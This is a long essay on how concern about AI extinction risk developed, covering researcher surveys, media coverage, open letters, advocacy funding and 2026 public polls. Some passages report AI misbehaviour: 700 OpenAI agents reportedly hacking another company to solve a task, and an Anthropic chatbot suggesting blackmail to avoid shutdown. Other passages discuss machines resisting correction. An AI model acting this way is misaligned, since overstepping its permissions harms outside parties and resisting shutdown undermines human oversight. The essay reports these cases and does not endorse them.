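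How people came to hold a belief can't settle whether it is true. Neural network researchers were also a small group who shared convictions that most of their field rejected, and they turned out to be right. AI researchers who dismiss the danger have a common interest too, since their careers depend on AI. But the critique does reduce the weight that agreement within the community deserves, because ten forecasters who have all read the same forum provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

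Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related point that by working outside universities, these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is having to persuade a reviewer who doesn't already agree.

### The split between AI safety and AI ethics

Joanna Bryson wanted to call the subject of the 2013 Beijing panel AI ethics, and Russell resisted. AI ethics and AI safety have since developed separate conferences, donors and literatures. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences when it surveyed authors at the "top AI venues". To someone in her field, AI Impacts was deciding who counts as an AI researcher when it chose which conferences to include.

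Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety disagree about evidence as well as priorities. An ethics researcher can usually point to people a system has already harmed, such as applicants a bank's software rejected because of their race. A safety researcher often has to argue about machines that nobody has built yet. Extinction would also affect everyone, while bias harms particular groups. In O'Donovan's survey, 8 per cent of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4 per cent of men.

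The subjects are much harder to separate than the people who study them. A lending program trained to reproduce past decisions will also reproduce past discrimination, which makes it a good example of a misspecified objective. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the definition that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would make repairing the lending program safety research. They find the definition appealing, but it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their field.

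A shared definition would not end the dispute, because much of it is over how to divide money and attention. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, told Scientific American that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". That is true of a rule requiring companies to test models before release, which could catch both bias and dangerous abilities, but not of a grant that can fund only one of two projects.

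### How alignment became ordinary

Language models gave AI researchers a practical reason to work on alignment. A model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If a user typed a question, the model might continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in such text. The model could often give a good answer, but users needed skill to get one.

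Companies needed their models to do what users wanted, so they adopted a method that safety researchers had helped develop. In this method, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second program rates highly. The method is alignment in the literal sense, and it helped turn a text predictor into a product companies could sell.

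Krueger dates the surge of interest to about 2020. For a while, he says, students wanted to work on alignment but their professors told them it was a waste of time. Within a few years, the usual attitude had become that alignment was obviously a problem but not an existential risk.

A survey by Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found the same gap. Of 111 AI experts, 47 per cent knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, but only 21 per cent knew "instrumental convergence" that well. This is Bostrom's thesis that most goals give a machine a reason to protect itself. Many researchers had therefore learned about the practical problem without learning the argument that makes it look dangerous. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of the term, which understates how widely people knew it.)

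A researcher can also reasonably accept the problem but reject the danger. When a chatbot misunderstands a request, its makers can see the bad answer and retrain the model. A researcher who has watched several generations of chatbots improve this way may well expect, as LeCun does, that engineers will keep correcting mistakes as they appear. A known weakness of this method is that it rewards answers people approve of, which aren't always correct. The difference matters more as models take on work that people can't easily check.

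### The surveys up to 2023

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013. They approached participants in two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Of the 549 people approached, 170 replied. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

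The survey's results depended heavily on who answered. People at AGI conferences gave existential catastrophe an average chance of 24 per cent, while the most-cited researchers gave it 8 per cent. MIRI's 2014 post used dates from the most-cited researchers, only 29 of whom had replied.

The AI Impacts surveys are larger and draw on a more typical group of researchers. For the 2023 survey, according to Grace's *FAQ* (2025), her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal. They offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15 per cent.

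The survey's most quoted question is how likely future advances in AI are to wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. The team put it to a random subset of the sample. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered, and their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent.

The two averages differ because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 per cent. Their median is 5 and their mean is 16.2, as in the survey, and two of the five put the risk at 10 per cent or more. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the survey's respondents put it at 10 per cent or more, depending on the question. Newspapers reported that "researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance", which is misleading because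 the researchers disagreed widely.

Other respondents saw different versions of the question. One asked about catastrophe within the next 100 years and also had a median of 5 per cent. Another asked only about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10 per cent. As a set of beliefs, these answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted himself, but the wording alone doubled the median answer.

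### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build machines that can outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. He was not opposed to safety research, and had attended the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and won a grant for work on cautious learning systems.

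His complaint about the assumption applies to a question on how good or bad the effects of such machines would be, but not to the extinction question. That question mentions only "future AI advances", so anyone who expects no such machines can answer 0 per cent.

Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is much harder to answer. To show that worried people had not inflated the survey's result, Grace looked at respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5 per cent, the same as in the full survey. This is good evidence against bias, but it also supports Dietterich's doubt, because people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median answer. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

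Grace also discusses an experiment by other researchers in which one group's estimates of the risk of extinction fell almost a millionfold after they were shown examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who really thinks the risk is tiny would naturally enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. She is probably right about most of her respondents, but she also says that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. She defends them on the more modest ground that the survey disproved the earlier claim that nobody in AI was worried.

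Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has received money from donors in the effective altruism movement, and some researchers suspect that this influenced its survey questions. Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone.

The median estimate of danger was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys. If researchers had been calm mainly because human-level AI seemed distant, their estimates of danger should have risen as the expected date moved closer. The surveys began in 2016, so they can't show what happened around 2013.

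Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. In July 2025 she wrote that the results should be out soon, in a reply reproduced in AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. That October she was still saying they would come out. The paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (16 November 2026) asked 241 language models the extinction question and still compared their answers with those researchers gave in 2023.

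### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS), to find out why experts disagree, and about 10 per cent replied. He found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may be uncontrollable and expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation. Karnofsky had drawn much the same distinction in 2012.

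Some researchers were both concerned and sceptical. Seventy-seven per cent of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both opinions. A researcher can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that Yudkowsky exaggerates it. Forty-two per cent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", so many still shared Ng's view.

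Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research explains much of the scepticism. People who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Roughly ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, who both knew the term and worried a great deal, so they may have produced much of the correlation. People may also read about the subject because they are already worried.

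He also ran a direct test, in which each respondent read one of four short passages, including an excerpt from Russell's reply to the critics on Edge. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible, but hardly anyone changed their mind, whichever passage they read. Either people had reasons for their views that a summary of the argument did not address, or a few minutes' reading was not enough. Only 87 people reached this stage, too few to detect a small effect.

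### Five per cent and three per cent

O'Donovan and colleagues, most of them sociologists of science at University College London, disliked the practice of asking researchers to predict catastrophe. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take an unpaid survey about their attitudes, and analysed 4,260 responses. The open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" was answered by 3,718 respondents, and the team sorted their answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people.

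| Survey | Responses analysed | Response rate | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | About one in three |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Field, 2025 | 111 | 10% | Agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
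| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | 4% | The one thing that worries researchers most | 3.4% named existential risk |

The 5 per cent from AI Impacts is the median probability that researchers gave to extinction, whereas the 3.4 per cent is the share of researchers who named extinction as their greatest worry. One figure depends little on the other. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent but worried most about misinformation, the median would be 5 per cent and nobody would name extinction as the greatest worry. If 3 researchers in 100 were certain of extinction and the other 97 thought it impossible, 3 per cent would name it and the median would be zero.

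The figures are compatible, but the combination is a little odd. A 5 per cent chance of losing everyone is an enormous expected loss, and someone who took that number literally might be expected to mention it before fake news. Perhaps people worry most about things that are already happening, or that they feel able to influence. Or perhaps many researchers give a probability when surveyed and rarely think about it afterwards, which is close to what Dietterich suspected.

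The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0 per cent, and had further categories for advanced AI, general fears about safety, and human disempowerment. The five categories add up to 12 per cent, slightly more than malicious use, the largest single category, but the true share may be lower because one answer could fall into up to three categories. The paper's abstract mentions only the 3 per cent, but Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that this figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control. Even on the broadest count, almost nine in ten researchers named something else.

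Both surveys may have missed particular kinds of people. O'Donovan's team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, counting everyone who started the survey, while Grace prefers 4 per cent, counting only the responses the team analysed. AI Impacts had a higher response rate by either measure, and it also checked whether those who replied differed from those who did not. Self-selection can have a very large effect. Before the talk at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent when asked a version of the AI Impacts question.

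Eighty-seven per cent of O'Donovan's respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. The same paper also describes a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41 per cent, expected both high risks and high benefits. Scientists in that group could truthfully say they were excited about AI or worried about it.

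All these answers came before the events of 2026. The Cybernews survey is the most recent, and its respondents sound more alarmed. Asked whether a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30 per cent found it very plausible and another 33 per cent somewhat plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. But "major risk" is much broader than extinction, and almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Only 103 people took part, so even with a perfectly random sample, the 30 per cent could easily be off by nine points in either direction.

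### Inside the laboratories in 2026

The people who build the most advanced models are a small part of any of these samples, and in 2026 some of them began to speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him as saying that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. In its summary, the newspaper combines the two statements and reports that Anthropic's safety researchers give a chance of more than 10 per cent for "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten.

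Coxon insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that executives choose sensible phrases for the press but express fear in private. If so, the public statements understate the worry, whereas critics of the companies suspect they exaggerate it. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but were caught in a race. His resignation makes him more believable than an executive with something to sell, though he can only report what colleagues told him.

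Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, also saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon.

Other experts were not convinced, including some who had worked at the same companies. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that the predictions of doom contain too little detail to test. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that AI could kill everyone with an engineered virus. He compared making one to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. He said that if making such a virus were easy, designing drugs would be easy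 too.

Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, suggested that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. That would explain how a system without hands could get the work done, but it does not answer Xing's objection, because the person would face the same difficult biology. Xing's objection, however, concerns only one method of killing people, not whether people could lose control of a system.

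Khlaaf is right that nobody can test a ten-year forecast of extinction in advance, but people can test parts of the argument, such as whether capable systems pursue a task in ways their makers would forbid. The L.A. Times reports that in the summer of 2026 a group of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. That supports the part about misspecified objectives, though the incident was far less severe than extinction.

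## How the concern reached the public

Most people outside AI research heard about the danger from newspapers, films and, later, online videos, rather than from surveys of researchers or papers on alignment. The first wave of coverage came in 2014. In April the film *Transcendence* prompted journalists to ask about superintelligent machines, and four scientists wrote a newspaper article in response. That summer Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out the argument in full, and by the end of the year Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had both warned that AI might be disastrous.

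### *Transcendence*

Russell was at a conference in Iceland when the American broadcaster National Public Radio called to ask for an interview about *Transcendence*, which had just opened in the United States. He hadn't seen it because he was living in Paris, where it would not open until June. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that he was about to stop in Boston for a Defense Department meeting, so he took a taxi from the airport to the nearest cinema showing the film. He watched activists who feared superintelligent AI shoot a Berkeley professor of AI, played by Johnny Depp. Russell, who was a Berkeley professor of AI himself, shrank down in his seat. The dying professor's mind ends up in a quantum supercomputer and soon threatens to take over the world.

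On 19 April the Huffington Post published an article about the film, written by Russell and the physicists Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The film had gone on general release only the day before, so either Russell saw it that day or his co-authors had written most of the article before he saw it. The second seems more likely, because The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest* credits Tegmark with rallying Hawking and the others.

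The Independent, a British newspaper, ran the article on 1 May as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). It begins by warning that dismissing very intelligent machines as science fiction is easy but could be "our worst mistake in history". The article predicts autonomous weapons first, then economic upheaval, and eventually machines that keep improving their own design. In the long term, it says, the effect of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". It reuses Russell's comparison with aliens, but humanity now replies, "we'll leave the lights on". It also says that hardly anyone does serious research on the question outside four non-profit institutes, one of which was Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute.

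The film gave the article an occasion but little else. Its machine is an uploaded person, so the plot doesn't address the risk of engineers giving a machine the wrong objectives, and it took only $103 million at the box office after costing at least $100 million to make. Hawking gave the article scientific standing. He had never worked on AI, but newspaper readers knew who he was, while most had never heard of Russell. The Independent put only Hawking's name in its headline.

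The article leaves out the argument Russell found most convincing. Hawking and his co-authors imagine machines that outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons people can't understand, but they don't explain why a machine would use these abilities against people. Readers had to supply a motive themselves, and they already knew several from films.

### Bostrom's book and its famous readers

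Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, argues that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal and that most goals would give it a reason to resist correction. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) calls the book a "dense meditation" but notes that it became a New York Times best-seller. He doesn't consider it deeply original, and thinks Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the edges of academic life. The book's supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides, which helped start the environmental movement.

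Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In October he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Hawking told the BBC that year that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to Edge's *Book excerpt* (2016). Bill Gates also recommended the book, and during a talk in China he asked how people could "not see what a huge challenge this is". These remarks added no new arguments to Bostrom's. They attached famous names to the concern, which mattered because a newspaper can cover Musk's opinion of a book much more easily than the orthogonality thesis.

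Academics took longer to respond. The journal *Futures* received a review of the book in September 2014 and published it in August 2015 as *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). By then the Future of Life Institute had chosen the research projects that Musk's donation would pay for.

In *Prometheus Wired*, an essay for New Left Review, Impett writes that since the book's success, people who talk about humanity destroying itself have increasingly shifted their attention from nuclear war and ecological catastrophe to AI. He also mocks the "hyperbolic titles" of the institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and Boston. The book probably contributed a lot to this change, but all three institutes and the article by Hawking and Russell predate it.

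### Hostile robots

When The Independent published the article, the technology site TechRadar reported it under the headline *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*. Hawking and his co-authors had mentioned Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, only as a minor product of the investment in AI, one that would probably look feeble beside what was coming. The headline may well have been a joke, but it presented one of the most harmless machines in the article as wanting to rule.

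Careful writers simplified the argument too. At the start of his profile, Khatchadourian sums up Bostrom's fears "in their simplest form" as the evolutionary worry that a smarter competitor might outmatch humanity, as people outmatched gorillas. But a competitor wants what its rivals have, while Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand has no goal involving people and becomes dangerous only if they or their resources affect the count. Musk's demon metaphor departs further from Bostrom's argument, since demons are malevolent by definition. Bostrom disliked science fiction, but even his wife teased him about "the Terminator and the robot army".

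The simplified version was easier to understand and easier to refute. If the danger is that machines will hate people or want to dominate them, engineers need only avoid building in hatred and ambition, and nobody was planning to do that. Pinker and Brooks made roughly this reply in 2014. A misspecified objective is harder to rule out because well-meaning engineers can produce one by accident.

Many AI researchers dismissed the worry along with the robots in the coverage. Oren Etzioni called it a "Frankenstein complex". Lanier again compared it to religion, and told Khatchadourian that one doesn't like to criticise other people's religions. Khatchadourian thought the debate had suffered from taking place on blogs and in the popular press instead of peer-reviewed journals, so that headlines were about either doom or a reprieve from it. Among those who took the worry seriously, Russell spent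 part of that autumn explaining that he was not worried about machines becoming conscious, and the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 kept journalists out. Eric Horvitz set out to measure the press coverage.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected every article The New York Times had published since January 1986, more than three million. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", about 8,000 in total. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, judged whether it was about AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which of 15 hopes and fears it contained.

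The share of articles that mentioned AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. Hopes for AI in medicine and fears about jobs also grew.

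Fast and Horvitz found a rise that began almost four years before Russell's panel in Beijing, and they report no break around 2013. They say the cause is unclear, but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting of the panel Horvitz had commissioned. The revival is a doubtful explanation for a rise that began in 2009, when few people outside the field had heard of deep learning.

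There is too little data on loss of control to date a change to a particular year. The workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticks were wrong. If the same was true of loss of control, more than 40 of the 231 mentions would be errors.

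The count also mixes arguments about objectives with stories about robots. The researchers defined loss of control by pointing to "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films and a 2014 film about a robot that escapes its maker. One of their examples of the fear is the 2009 report on Horvitz's panel, which opened with alarmed scientists although the panel had been sceptical. They found a similar rise among users of Reddit, an online forum, between 2010 and 2015. They measured it with a program trained on the newspaper paragraphs to recognise the fear, so it would have reproduced any mistakes the workers made.

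### The letters of 2023

ChatGPT started a second wave of public concern. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Russell, Bengio and Musk signed it. The laboratories did not pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for their work on the harms of language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored people AI companies were already exploiting. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In an article for TIME, quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he wrote that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected "every single member of the human species" to die soon after.

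In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority worldwide, as should reducing dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They signed even though it used the words "risk" and "extinction", which Russell's 2015 letter had avoided so that almost anyone could sign it.

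The one-sentence statement didn't explain how AI might cause extinction, so a person who feared terrorists using chatbots could sign it as readily as one who feared an AI with a misspecified objective. It also contained no specific request. An executive could sign it and still order more computers, which is partly why some critics took it for advertising.

The public seemed to agree with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters endorsed the statement's exact words in a YouGov poll that July. About 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did so the following year. People tend to agree with respectable-sounding statements in polls, so the 70 per cent is probably too high. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that, given a choice in what looks like the same YouGov poll, 72 per cent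 of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Five months earlier, according to Vox, calling for a slowdown had been practically taboo in the technology industry.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that because companies train AI systems instead of programming them, nobody chooses the goals a system ends up with, and that a superintelligent one would almost certainly have goals that leave no room for people. Russell's original version of the argument had engineers stating the wrong objective, but language models better fit this version, in which engineers never get to state one. The book's title is easy to remember, but it leaves out the uncertainty other researchers had expressed. Bostrom had written that many agents would be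 likely to protect themselves, and even Paul Christiano, whose estimates frightened Hinton, gives odds rather than a certainty.

Transformer describes the book as part of a sharp change of course by two men who for decades had treated persuading the public as a distraction. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. In March Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco against the race to build AI. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended.

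On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a man, and an online account in his name had posted about the book. People in the industry blamed the attack on "doomers". PauseAI, a campaign group whose chat forum the man had reportedly used, condemned the violence. Transformer points out that decades of climate warnings have not led to attacks on oil executives, though one might expect such attacks if frightening people were enough to make them violent.

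Supporters of AI safety disagree about whether to seek a mass following. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement would end up campaigning for whatever attracts supporters, such as a ban on new data centres, and would drop the issue of extinction. He thinks the cause's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could ruin both. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to the constituencies that organise. Leicht's fear about dilution seems well founded. But extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, so a campaign only about extinction would have few supporters.

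### Paying for attention

For about ten years, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade universities, governments and think tanks to take the danger seriously. In 2025 some of the groups they support began paying people who make online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course for people who already make videos for a living, including a former climate activist and someone who until recently reviewed romance novels. At least 60 per cent of what they make during the course must be about AI's effects on society.

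The viewing figures of ControlAI, a British non-profit, show why these groups pay for videos on other channels. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one video it paid another channel to make had 1.6 million and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored had 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million.

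View counts don't measure how many people share the concern. *SciShow* presenter Hank Green told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Many of the sponsored videos don't mention extinction, and some only explain how researchers measure progress in AI.

The campaigns also distort the message, much as TechRadar's headline did. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it. He then found a more lethal detail deep in Anthropic's paper, changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and got 10 million views. In 2014 the people who were worried about AI could blame journalists for the stories about hostile robots, but Spartz shares their concern.

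Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, objects for a different reason. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has split policymakers into supporters and opponents of AI safety, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### An audience at Harvard

Soares and Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, measured how much one evening of persuasion changed people's estimates of the risk from AI. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models may understand human values better than earlier systems because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly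 permanent loss of power.

Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

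The audience was very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent of the 89 respondents already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 people who attended are missing from the results, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. Respondents had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. People who have just heard a speaker may also want to give the answer the speaker would like, even anonymously. Soares also helped to write the study of his own talk.

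It is still plausible that newcomers are easier to persuade than experts, because an argument has most effect on people who are hearing it for the first time. Field's survey of AI experts is consistent with this, since short written arguments changed hardly anyone's mind. In 2026, most of the public had still not heard the arguments for concern about AI.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached far more people than any paid video. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and it caused a much bigger stir when Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Hubinger replied weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and many readers took his reply for a blunder or a marketing trick. Axios compares his estimate of the risk to an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing before take-off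 that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, though researchers may use such a number to express deep uncertainty.

News outlets then had to explain how AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and systems that improve themselves too fast for people to follow. It mentions a machine "misaligned from human goals" in half a sentence and doesn't explain how a machine would become misaligned. It gives more space to the odds, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts at 99.99 per cent, while LeCun thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton has given a figure himself, but says that anyone who does so is "just making a wild guess". Coverage in 2026 mostly gave readers a number without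 the argument for the concern, which had also been missing in 2014, when readers got a famous name instead.

### What the polls measure

Several pollsters questioned Americans in the weeks after Coxon's post. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey for Politico from 13 to 15 September, while the story was still in the headlines. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC followed in October with "Most adults think AI is developing too fast", and the Los Angeles Times ran the AP's report on that poll as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). For comparison, Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025.

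| Subject | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Politico, September 2026 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| Extinction | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| Misuse or loss of control | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 52% worry more about people using AI to do harm, 33% about AI agents acting alone |
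| Jobs | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 71% worry that AI will put many people out of work permanently |
| Disinformation and political chaos | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 77% are concerned |
| Speed | AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly |

The public ranks extinction below other worries about AI, but a large majority can still say they are concerned about it because the questions differ. People asked about one danger at a time can express concern about all of them, but they have to choose between dangers when asked to rank them. AI researchers' answers to different surveys showed the same pattern. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of respondents said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. If they meant it literally, about one American adult in six was working and saving for retirement as usual while expecting the world to end, so many of them were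 probably expressing dislike of AI.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, but that even more worry about people using it to harm others. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

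Public support for restricting AI depends heavily on the options pollsters offer. In CBS's poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down. Quinnipiac offered the option of stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 30 per cent chose it. Politico asked about a pause, and 48 per cent were in favour. All three surveys date from the same month, so the differences probably come more from the wording than from changes in opinion.

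Worry about extinction has grown mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. In the Politico poll, 72 per cent of people on the left saw at least a moderate risk, against 61 per cent on the right, though The Blaze presents the poll as a sign that the two sides share the fear. People may be following politicians they trust, since Donald Trump opposes a slowdown and Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence.

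### The midterm elections

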